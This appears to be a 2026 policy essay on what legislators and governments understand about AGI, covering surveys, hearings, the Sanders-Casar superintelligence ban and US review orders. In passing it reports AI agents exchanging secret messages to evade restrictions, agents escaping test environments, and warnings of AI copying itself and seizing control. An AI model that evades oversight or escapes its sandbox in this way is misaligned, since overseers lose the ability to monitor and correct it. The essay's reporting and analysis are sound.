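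*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. Learning about safety may make people more worried, or worried people may have more reason to read about it. Either way, a sample full of people who work on AI risk will probably be more worried than officials in general.

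Another reason for caution is that the Future of Life Institute, which paid for the survey, campaigns on AI risk. It hosts a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely. One of its staff advised on the project and, in the press release, called the results "a wake up call for policymakers". The Institute for Security and Technology says its supporters don't determine its conclusions.

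A funder can influence a survey by encouraging questions that are likely to produce alarming headlines, even if it never alters the answers. The comparison between risk and tolerance is that sort of question. However, the full report is more careful than the publicity about it, and it includes results that a campaigner might have preferred to leave out, such as the low estimates of extinction risk and one respondent's complaint that leaders have "focused too much on the risk". The Forecasting Research Institute, which specialises in this kind of survey, helped design it, and two of the institute's staff are among the report's authors.

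Bridget Williams, one of those two, said her organisation had found national security officials very difficult to reach. The survey is probably the best available evidence of what such officials think about AGI, provided readers treat it as a survey of officials who already follow the subject.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

An older pair of surveys covered officials with much less connection to AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compares the answers of 524 local elected officials in 2022 with those of 504 in 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the comparison gives some idea of how officials responded to their first encounter with a capable chatbot.

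Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%. Samples of this size would rarely differ by more than about six points by chance alone, so opinion almost certainly changed. But officials' expectations of how AI would affect the country did not change significantly, and most still felt they knew too little to make decisions about it.

The officials had therefore become more supportive of regulating AI, but their views about what it would do had not clearly changed. They may have been responding to news coverage, worried constituents or national politicians, who often discussed regulation in 2023. The whole change can't be attributed to ChatGPT, because there was no comparison group of officials who had never heard of it.

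Across both years, officials were much more likely to answer "don't know" about AI's future effects than about policies for dealing with them. Large majorities supported stricter data privacy rules (80%) and retraining for workers who lose their jobs to automation (76%), while 58% opposed a universal basic income. Local politicians had dealt with privacy, unemployment and welfare long before AI, and could answer the policy questions based on their existing political views.

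These surveys are now mainly of historical interest, because they took place before all the models and incidents of 2026 and because local officials have no power over frontier AI companies. But the result is still a reason for caution when interpreting newer polls, since an official who supports AI regulation may have no view about AGI.

### Officials who use AI

The consultancy Penta Group surveyed 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and federal agencies, and Axios published the results in April 2026 in *AI use surges among policymakers*. Six in ten said they used AI at least once a day. The most common uses were background research (42%), writing and editing (40%) and brainstorming (34%). Republicans were more likely than Democrats to use it daily (69% to 57%).

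Officials who use chatbots daily can learn some things that a briefing can't teach them. An official who has seen a chatbot summarise a 200-page bill in a minute, but include a clause that isn't in the bill, knows something about its speed and reliability. Officials who have never tried one depend more on what companies tell them.

But using AI teaches people very little about the properties that make AGI important. A staffer who asks a chatbot for a memo sees one copy of a released model doing one task. Even after a year of daily use, she might never consider that the company can run 100,000 copies at once, that its next model may be much better, or that its engineers are using AI to build that model.

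Officials' personal experience with chatbots can also lead them to underestimate or overestimate AI. An official who sees a chatbot make a silly mistake may conclude that AGI is decades away, although the company's best unreleased model might not make that mistake. An official who gets an elegant speech from a chatbot in ten seconds may overestimate how well it would handle a month of unsupervised work.

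Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reports a similar gap between use and understanding among 40 members of Ohio's legislature who answered an anonymous poll in March 2026. Most said they used AI in their work and thought it made them more efficient, but they were confused and undecided about how to regulate it and who should do so. The respondents were fewer than a third of the legislature's 132 members, and being unsure about regulation is not proof of ignorance, since many experts are unsure too.

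Penta's survey also found that 27% of policymakers say AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025 and on a par with experts and web searches. This use of AI gives AI companies a new way to reach officials that no lobbying register covers. An aide who asks ChatGPT whether Congress should require licences for frontier models is consulting a product of a company that the licences would bind. The company has a stake in the answer, but the aide may not think of the exchange as hearing from a company. The survey provides no evidence on whether such answers are balanced.

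### Other legislators

Other recent surveys of American legislators and their staff concern AI regulation. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57% of congressional aides want a mix of federal and state rules. Punchbowl News' April survey, *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), found that only 11% of respondents thought a federal AI framework was likely to pass in the current Congress. Daniel Schiff, of Purdue University, and colleagues used answers from 129 state legislators in 44 states to study how AI becomes a partisan issue. These results help explain the politics of AI, but answering the first two questions requires no knowledge of AGI.

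In May 2023, the polling firm YouGov surveyed a representative sample of 108 British members of Parliament (MPs) for Appraise, a network of people who work on AI policy. According to Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), 44% of MPs felt optimistic about AI, but only 23% felt they understood what it would mean for citizens and society. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that 69% had no confidence in existing regulators' ability to govern AI.

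The 23% is based on MPs' own assessments of how well they understood AI, which some may have overestimated and others underestimated. Other answers suggest that many MPs had not formed a view. Carter reports in *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do — And Not Do?* that 32% either didn't know or had no leaning on whether AI should decide when to remove harmful content, which was already a common use of it.

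Appraise surveyed MPs before the 2024 election replaced about half of them, so its results can't show what MPs think now. Its topics included jobs, fairness, the speed of AI development and particular uses of AI, but apparently not AGI. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 125 British lawmakers have since backed a campaign to recognise superintelligence as a security threat, but this doesn't show what other lawmakers think.

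No one seems to have published a survey of a representative group of US members of Congress, British MPs, members of the European Parliament or other national legislators on when they expect AGI or what they think it would mean. The 2026 national security survey included some people who had worked in or for Congress, but far too few to represent it.

A survey of officials about AGI would be practical, at least in Britain. Savanta's *Deliberative Democracy Polling* (2026) surveyed 100 MPs and 100 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures online in autumn 2025, on a subject less urgent than AI. The answers were weighted by party, region, age and length of service.

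None of the polls above directly tests what officials understand about AGI. Asking legislators whether they understand AI measures their confidence. A survey could also test their understanding by asking how long a company that had spent months training a model would need to start a second copy on spare machines. A legislator who answered "months" would have missed the difference between training a model and copying it, even if he expected AGI by 2032.

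## What legislators say about AGI in public

Even without a survey, anyone can look up what national legislators have said about AI in hearings, interviews and press releases. In 2026, a blogger used such statements to try to find the members of the US Congress who take AGI seriously, and a journalist used them to sort members by whether they are for or against AI in general.

### A search for members who take AGI seriously

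In January 2026 the blogger spent a few hundred dollars having AI models classify every member of Congress. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for each member's statements. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored members on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about AI as a danger to humanity, and how far competition with China drove their views.

About 20 of the 535 members (less than 4%) scored high on AGI. Claude found no substantial statement about AI from 151 members. Those who did speak about AI usually mentioned China, regardless of party, and the most conservative members were more likely to mention only China.

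The blogger saw no party split on AGI. The published list has 10 Republicans, 10 Democrats and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent. However, most of the members with the highest scores on danger to humanity were Democrats.

The list quotes nearly every member, so readers can check the scoring. On a lenient reading, 9 of the 21 entries concern AGI or its dangers. Representative Brad Sherman expects "new species possessing intelligence which surpasses our own", and reminds listeners what happened to the Neanderthals. The other 12 are much weaker. Representative Eric Burlison called AI one of the century's most consequential technologies, which someone could say without having heard of AGI. Senator Mike Rounds warned about people using AI to create pandemics. Representative Nancy Mace talked about falling behind China. Representative Dan Crenshaw's entry has no quotation, only a note that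 he once recorded a podcast with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects superintelligence to kill everyone.

A weak quotation doesn't prove that the score was wrong, because GPT-4o had more material to read than the quotation. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal are on the list with vague remarks, but they wrote the bill that defines loss of control. The list also leaves out Representative Ritchie Torres, who told a hearing in June 2025 that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century.

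The figure of "about 20" is a rough estimate, because even a small error rate matters when so few members qualify. If GPT-4o wrongly gave a high score to 2% of the roughly 380 members with statements, it would add seven or eight false names to a list of 21. The blogger checked some of the scores and found them reasonable but noisy. Still, the errors would have to be very large for the true number to be a majority of Congress.

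The blogger also noticed that three of the members who spoke best about AI safety had technical training. Bill Foster is a physicist who worked with neural networks in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer was studying for a master's in machine learning at 75. Jay Obernolte also has technical training, but he was sceptical about AI risk in 2024.

### For or against AI

In mid-2026 Anusha Mathur, a journalist at the news site NOTUS, collected enough statements and bills to classify 256 legislators as "critical", "positive" or "mixed" on AI. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were positive, and nearly 60% of the Democrats were critical. Fewer than 15% of the Republicans were critical, and fewer than 15% of the Democrats were positive.

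This party split is compatible with the blogger's finding because the two classifications measure different things. Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator, has said that the finish line of the AI race may be AGI. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic representative, wants to keep AI off the market until it is safe. The blogger counted both because they take AGI seriously, although they want nearly opposite policies. Mathur could label a member without any reference to AGI. Her example of a typical positive case is Senator Mike Lee, who wants easier permits for AI infrastructure. A Democrat who objects to data centres because they raise electricity bills would probably count as critical. The blogger's list is also too short to rule out a modest difference between the parties.

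Mathur then emailed every member to ask whether she had sorted them correctly. Ten agreed to interviews and 38 more sent statements. Staff of Democrats she had labelled critical called, emailed and texted her, anxious to explain that their boss had a more nuanced view. Her final version had a dozen fewer critical Democrats than her first. That is 9% of the 134 Democrats she sorted, so the critical share must have been nearly 70% before the complaints. Only one Democrat objected to being called positive. The only Republican request came from a staffer who wanted their boss moved from mixed to positive.

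Representative Dave Min was one of the members she reclassified. In April he had said that if Congress didn't start thinking about AI's effects, "I fear that we're going to have a revolution on our hands." In his reply to Mathur, he wrote that AI was producing innovation that was "exciting in so many ways" before mentioning safety and jobs. He may well believe both, but anyone who had collected only one of the statements would have put him in a different group.

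Democrats had several reasons to avoid the critical label. A Brookings Institution researcher cited the AI industry's election spending to Mathur, and some Democrats worry about falling behind China. The episode suggests that any classification of members by their public statements partly measures how their press offices want them to look.

### What members asked in hearings

Hearings give a better idea of what legislators understand, because members have to respond to witnesses and sometimes stray from their prepared remarks. In June 2025 the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on why American AI must lead. The witnesses were Jack Clark of Anthropic, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network (the group that lobbies on superintelligence) and Thomas Mahnken, a defence specialist.

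The blogger thezvi watched the whole hearing and complained in *Congress Asks Better Questions* that most of it was about beating China. By thezvi's account, 14 members spoke and about five raised AGI, superintelligence or AI that does its own research. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, written the same week, was more positive and described some of the questions as the kind asked by people who understand the technology.

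Three members showed that they had thought about what AGI could do:

- Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, observed that programmers don't write a modern AI system's rules one by one, and that AI would soon do its own research and development. He asked which line China must not be allowed to cross. Beall answered that it was automated AI research.
- Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether a country that lost control of its AI, "including our own", could create an independent AGI that the whole world would have to deal with.
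- Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, warned of a "rogue AI army" with help from a film clip. He said he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people.

Moran described the start of recursive self-improvement, and Tokuda recognized that loss of control would be dangerous whichever country it began in. But Tokuda was quoting Beall's written testimony back to him, and she asked her question last, with no time left for an answer. Congressional staff often draft members' questions, so a precise question may show what an aide understands rather than what the member does.

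Krishnamoorthi's idea has a more basic problem. As thezvi pointed out, nobody knows how to make sure that an AGI is aligned with human values. A law could still forbid companies to release an AGI until they had shown it was aligned, but officials would need a test for alignment. No such test exists, and Krishnamoorthi's description did not cover this.

The hearing also gave an unusually public view of how a company informs legislators. Clark told members that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a data center" could be possible by late 2026 or early 2027. Representative Ro Khanna then asked whether the law should require outside verification of companies' safety tests. Clark replied that it was too early, and that government and industry first had to agree on the tests, ideally within a year. Anthropic's chief executive had made much the same argument against California's SB 1047. On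 Clark's timelines, the tests could be ready only months before the technology they were meant to assess, and any law requiring verification would come after the tests.

Thezvi mainly criticised Clark for leaving things out. When members asked about jobs, Clark talked about training and gathering data, although his boss, Dario Amodei, had recently predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. Beall, not Clark, told the committee that people might become "not just unemployed, but unemployable". Clark may have wanted to avoid losing a sceptical audience, but members who relied on him alone would have heard a milder forecast than Amodei was giving elsewhere.

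### Two meetings with fewer cameras

Foster and Lieu attended the forum on AGI at the Capitol in September 2025. According to the Federation of American Scientists, one speaker there defined AGI as scalable mental labour, like millions of programmers "limited not by their speed or ability, but solely by compute". This is a good explanation, very close to the idea of scalable AGI, and it covers copying as well as skill. The forum followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not who said it, and nothing shows what Foster and Lieu made of the definition.

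In April 2026 a House Oversight subcommittee held a round table on AI and American power with executives, academics and policy specialists. It came shortly after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, while most of Congress was busy with surveillance law and the war with Iran. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news story reposted by Rep. Dave Min's office, describes members taking turns voicing their anxieties.

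Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether any panelist believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us", but recommended that government fund safety research. Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, feared that Congress would fail to act and that in ten years "the house is on fire". Burlison compared one company's automated factories to *Star Trek* and later asked what congressional districts should do to attract AI firms.

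The members were more frightened and less precise than those at the China hearing. Crane asked about extinction but didn't describe how it might happen. Others asked about fake pornography, chatbots that handle government data, and military AI that might refuse to kill for moral reasons. These are real problems, but solving them wouldn't necessarily prepare a legislator for AGI.

Beall was on the panel again. He helped inform both of the congressional discussions that came closest to AGI, so legislators' ideas about it don't come only from companies.

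### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who leads the House's progressive members, went much further in September 2026 with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to the summary from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would

- permanently ban superintelligence
- pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules
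- make it US policy to seek similar bans around the world
- punish violations with up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

The bill defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. A system that only matches people is AGI, so the bill would ban AGI as well. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office first announced the bill in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, which described systems that "surpass human intelligence". A legislator who had read only the announcement could back the bill without realising that it also covers AGI. If frontier models already have general intelligence, as some scientists think, the bill would presumably ban them.

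The bill would also ban any system with one of six "precursor" traits. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others include the ability to deceive people, help design weapons of mass destruction or modify its own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The list suggests that the sponsors, or their staff, understand how AGI might lead to superintelligence and why people might lose control of it.

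*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), from the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that current models already have these traits. The sponsors said in their own press release that today's AI can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". If so, companies that possess such models would be breaking the law as soon as it took effect, and the bill punishes recklessness as well as intent. The sponsors might reply that they want to stop today's frontier models, since the bill also pauses their development. But a pause would let companies keep their existing models, so legislators ought to know whether they are voting to pause development or to ban models that already exist.

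Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, supports an AI agency and possibly a pause of several years. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), he opposes a permanent ban by one country because it would leave the US behind. He would let companies build more powerful systems once they had convinced a capable independent authority that people could control them. This would give companies a reason to do safety research, since success would earn them permission to continue, but it depends on the authority being able to tell whether the systems really are controllable.

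In the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), Adam Thierer and Nicholas Thielman note that Sanders had also proposed taking half of the frontier AI companies into public ownership and using AI profits to fund public programmes. They see a contradiction, arguing that the more he restricts AI, the less money there will be to share. The proposals are in tension, but they aren't contradictory, because narrower AI could still earn a great deal and someone might want public ownership mainly for control.

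### Where Sanders got his warnings

*Bernie Sanders’ War on Big Tech Just Became Their Perfect Ad Campaign* (Bolt, 2026), a column on a conservative site, argues that Sanders has uncritically accepted the industry's sales pitch about how powerful its products are. Sanders does rely heavily on companies for evidence. When he announced his bill, he cited incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed, including one in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents exchanged secret messages to get around their restrictions. He also quoted promises by OpenAI and Meta to stop development if their systems became too dangerous, and presented the bill as a way to hold them to those promises.

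Besides the companies, Sanders cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field who warn of human extinction. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path.

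A captured legislator would also be unlikely to propose this bill, since it could send the executives Sanders quotes to prison. Sanders seems to have accepted companies' claims about the power of their technology but rejected the policies they want. An official can therefore get beliefs about AGI from the industry without serving its interests, and a study of capture that looks only at policy would miss this influence.

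### Prospects and rivals

Sanders declared AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech on 2 December, though only the president can formally declare one. He plans to reintroduce the ban in 2027. Curi (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* that Abdul El-Sayed, newly elected to the Senate from Michigan, has backed similar ideas. Gioino (2026) notes in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that Sanders will have a Senate majority behind him in January. That majority won't necessarily support a ban, since it includes many Democrats, and Democratic staff hurried to tell Mathur that they were not anti-AI.

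Others in Congress favor milder measures. Khanna called for an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards. In mid-2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House introduced a bill that would set some national safety guidelines but limit states' power to regulate AI developers, according to NOTUS. Even Brendan Steinhauser's Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the dangers of superintelligence, did not endorse Sanders and Casar's bill, though it praised the two lawmakers.

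Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (RSI) alone, which he thinks some Republicans might support. He posted "Ban RSI" in early November. The day before, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. If Casar was responding to METR, it would be a rare case of an outside evaluator prompting a legislator to act on AGI.

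### British parliamentarians

The clearest public statement from British lawmakers is one that more than 125 of them have backed for ControlAI, a non-profit that wants to prevent superintelligence. In it, they call superintelligence a security threat and ask for binding rules on the most powerful systems. The Guardian reported in December 2025, when just over 100 had signed, that they came from several parties and included a former defence secretary. The newspaper named Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, among ControlAI's backers.

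The signatories include MPs, members of the House of Lords, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The two houses at Westminster have more than 1,300 members, so even if all the signatories sat there, they would make up less than a tenth of the membership.

Signing is stronger evidence than a passing remark, because each signatory had to agree to a text that names superintelligence. But campaigners wrote the text, and it contains no date, so a peer could sign because she expects superintelligence by 2030 or because she thinks it would be dangerous if anyone ever built it. Signing also commits the lawmakers to very little, since they don't have to vote for anything and most of them have no part in writing the government's bills.

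### Reading the words

The table rates some of these statements on the four levels of understanding. The ratings apply only to the statements, because the people who made them may understand much more than they said.

| Legislator | Statement or action | Level it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Burlison (Republican) | Compared AI in factories to *Star Trek* | None |
| Ricketts (Republican) | Said the AI race's finish line may be AGI | 1: has heard of AGI |
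| Moran (Republican) | Said AI would soon do its own research | 3, for AI research |
| Tokuda (Democrat) | Asked whether lost control could create an independent AGI | 3, for human control |
| Torres (Democrat) | Said the first country to superintelligence would set the world's rules | 3, for power |
| Sanders and Casar | Introduced a ban with listed precursor traits | 4: acts on the implications |

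Each member at level 3 described one of the four implications. Torres gave no date, so he may not think superintelligence is plausible within years. None of the six statements mentions copying. Sanders came closest of any legislator with his account of the 1,000 OpenAI agents, but the test in the summary of his bill is what a system can do, with no mention of how many copies a company may run.

Legislators also have reasons to say things about AGI that they don't quite believe. In a hearing about China, a member who calls AGI the finish line of a race sounds tough without needing a view on whether anyone can build it. Voters also reward alarm. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, cites a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The article also reports that voters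 had just passed 46 of 47 local measures against data centres, which Sanders mentioned in his speech. However, Sanders had said before January 2026 that fears of AI running the world were "not quite so outrageous", so his worry predates the election results.

Fear of looking foolish, by contrast, can lead legislators to say less about AGI than they believe. Even Sanders, who is 85 and has little to lose, told the Senate he expected people to call him "an alarmist". A first-term member who privately expects AGI by 2030 might decide to talk about chatbots and children instead. Some of the 151 members with no statement on AI may be silent for this reason, though most have probably just had other priorities.

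The most informative statements are those that don't help the speaker. Moran and Crane belong to a party that mostly wants light regulation, yet both asked about dangers that would justify heavy regulation. Beyer has spent years doing machine learning coursework in the evenings, which few voters will hear about. He also says he doesn't accept assurances that AGI is far away or that people could always unplug it, because he does not want to be "calmed down by people who don't take the risk seriously".

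## What governments do about AGI, and whether they can check company claims

A government's actions are usually better evidence of what it believes than its members' speeches. A legislator gives up almost nothing by warning about superintelligence, but a government that spends money, signs an order or gives an agency new powers has to give up something else. Actions can still mislead, because a government might pay for data centres either because it expects AGI or because it wants construction jobs, and one that does nothing may have considered the warnings and disagreed.

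### American plans up to early 2026

In November 2024 the U.S.–China Economic and Security Review Commission made 32 recommendations to Congress, the first of which was a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. It wanted multi-year contracts for the leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and a military priority rating for the equipment they needed. The commission described AGI as something that would surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to a definition of superintelligence. Its recommendation included nothing about how people would keep such a system under control.

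Congress never created the programme. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 and compared it to the Manhattan Project. Its purpose is to use AI to speed up scientific research, not to build AGI.

Ben Buchanan, President Biden's former adviser on AI, gave an unusually frank account of how a government can expect AGI without being ready for it. In March 2025, two months after leaving the White House, he told the New York Times podcaster Ezra Klein that extraordinarily capable AI would probably arrive during Trump's term. The Biden administration had set up a testing institute, restricted chip sales to China and required companies to report their largest training runs. But when Klein asked about mass job losses, Buchanan described the problem much better than any plan for dealing with it. Former officials have a reason to appear far-sighted, but Buchanan was also admitting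 a gap in his own work.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 doesn't mention AGI. The official website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, presents it as part of "a race to achieve global dominance" and divides it into sections on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Some of the plan would still help a government prepare for AGI. Its priorities include evaluations, national security assessments and interpretability, according to *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. Interpretability is research into why a model produces the output it does, which people would need to understand before trusting an AGI.

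In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Pentagon, in which he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment normally means that an AI system pursues the goals people intend, though Hegseth didn't define it. The trade-off could be sensible for software that sorts satellite photographs, because an officer can correct its mistakes the next day. It is much harder to defend for a system that people might be unable to correct, and the strategy didn't distinguish between the two.

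### The order and memorandum of June 2026

The June order on reviewing new models is the closest the US has come to a federal safety procedure for frontier AI. The text, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out how it should work:

1. The director of the NSA uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
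2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building will count.
3. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations running critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences first.

Every step by the developer is voluntary under Trump's AI executive order, which explicitly rules out any mandatory licence. Some officials had previously talked in public of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

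The procedure suits a model like Mythos better than it would suit AGI. An AGI would probably hack well enough to qualify for review, but the benchmarks cover only hacking. The 30 days also count back from a release. The order would not require a company to tell anyone if it trained an AGI and ran 100,000 copies on its own research for months before planning to release anything.

*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for legislators, points out other gaps. Large developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks. The order also provides no new money. According to the briefing, the order continues a shift from safety, such as making AI follow human values, towards security, such as protecting systems from cyberattacks.

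Three days later Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which covers AI in the military and intelligence agencies. It calls for "deep, proactive partnerships with industry" and for getting the most advanced models to national security staff "without delay". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets this as a shift in priority from governance to fast adoption.

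The memorandum requires any AI that these agencies adopt to be "steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is almost exactly what people would lack after a loss of control. But the requirement covers only systems that agencies adopt, so it wouldn't apply to an AGI that a company kept for its own use.

Under another clause, companies must get the government's approval before disabling or substantially changing a system that the military depends on. Officials had an obvious reason to want this after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. But the clause could also delay a company that had found a dangerous fault and wanted to switch the model off.

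The memorandum also ordered a training curriculum, due in early October 2026, on the abilities and limits of the most advanced AI and what it means for national security. A good course could explain copying and recursive self-improvement to thousands of officials, though the memorandum requires neither topic. The memorandum also ordered a "strategic reserve" of AI experts from outside government. Many people with the right skills work for AI companies, so the reserve may bring in conflicts of interest along with expertise.

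Neither June document mentions AGI or superintelligence.

### Rules that the public can't read

The voluntary framework that the order called for took shape in early August. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies met officials at the White House to settle it, and that smaller AI companies were unhappy with the secrecy. In September, the government still hadn't published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it.

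There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. A developer who knew the questions could train a model to pass them, and a foreign spy could learn from them what American models can do. It is less clear why the companies' and the government's duties need to be secret. A legislator who can't see those duties can't tell how much a company has promised when it claims to follow the framework.

The Super Intelligence Force took over the administration's dealings with AI companies in October, but it doesn't fill the gap in legal authority. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reported that it had no budget and no statutory powers. Jay Clayton, its best-known leader, may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Vice President JD Vance had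 already said that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

Another of the force's leaders, Andrew Ferguson, does have legal powers through his main job as chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can compel companies to hand over documents. Stan reported that Ferguson had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the non-profit tester METR over agents that escaped their test environments. He is therefore investigating two of the companies that the force is supposed to work with. Officials may still learn more from the investigation than from the voluntary framework, because the companies can't decline to answer.

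### Britain, the European Union and China

British officials considered AGI earlier than most. In October 2023 the Government Office for Science published scenarios for 2030. In one of them, a company launches a product it calls AGI, and the evidence seems to support the claim. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", but the bill to introduce them has been delayed repeatedly. Britain has spent money on testing instead, which suggests its government takes the risk seriously but doesn't want to be the first to impose costs on American companies.

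The European Union has gone furthest in law. Its AI Act of 2024 regulates "general-purpose AI" and doesn't use the term AGI. It puts extra duties on the most capable models, which it presumes to include any trained with more than 10^25 operations. The training run in the worked example would use 10^27, a hundred times that threshold. The Act's preamble also lists the risk of models "making copies of themselves" or training other models. Few official texts come closer to describing scalable AGI. An accompanying code of practice calls for companies to assess the risk of losing control. Most of the large American developers have signed it, but Meta refused.

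According to Stan, the EU also ratified the Council of Europe's treaty on AI in May 2026. The treaty mainly concerns human rights and democracy, so ratifying it is weak evidence that Europe's governments expect AGI.

Technology founders in China also meet the country's leaders, but under very different conditions. In February 2025 Xi Jinping held a symposium in Beijing with business leaders, including Liang Wenfeng, whose company DeepSeek says its aim is AGI. The official account was mostly about supporting private business. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, also attended. In 2020 regulators had stopped the stock market launch of his finance company days after he criticised them in a speech. That episode gives founders a strong reason to tell Xi what he wants to hear.

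Two months later the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, held a study session on AI with a professor from Xi'an. Xi called for self-reliance in chips and basic software and for AI "strongly oriented toward applications". He also wanted systems to warn of risks early and respond to emergencies. The official summary didn't mention AGI.

In April 2023, a meeting of China's Politburo called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. In 2024, a national standards committee warned in a safety framework that AI might one day copy itself, seek outside power and try to take control from people. Parts of the Chinese state have therefore considered the danger, but the leadership's priority in 2025 was putting AI to work in factories and public services. The US government may be racing towards AGI when China's leaders haven't made it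 their goal.

Outsiders can't be sure whether China has a state AGI programme, since it would have strong reasons to keep one secret. Diplomacy hasn't settled the question either. AI executives joined the leaders at the G7 summit in France in June 2026, and all 193 United Nations members met in Geneva in July to discuss AI. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the United States and China as moving further apart.

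### Three government testing bodies

Officials who want to check a company's claims about a model can turn to three main civilian bodies. The US centre was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An order has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The British and European staff figures are the latest widely reported ones, from 2025.

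| | US centre | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Perhaps 40, judging from its budget | More than 100 technical staff | More than 125, many of them not testers |
| Money | $10 million a year | About £66 million a year | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| Can it demand access to a model? | No | No | Yes, since August 2026 |
| Can it stop a release? | No | No | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

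The estimate of 40 assumes that each person costs $250,000 a year, including overheads, and that no money goes to computers. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, calls the centre "tiny" and puts its budget at about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Meta reported spending $13.1 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, more than the centre gets in a year.

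The centre has also lacked stable leadership. A director hired in April 2026 lost the job within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). By November the head of its parent agency was running the centre part-time, and the centre had stopped publishing its research.

The centre's independence is also in doubt. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior staff would move to the White House. ABC News found that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the administration could soften findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, since a White House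 that values the centre's work may also want to control what it publishes.

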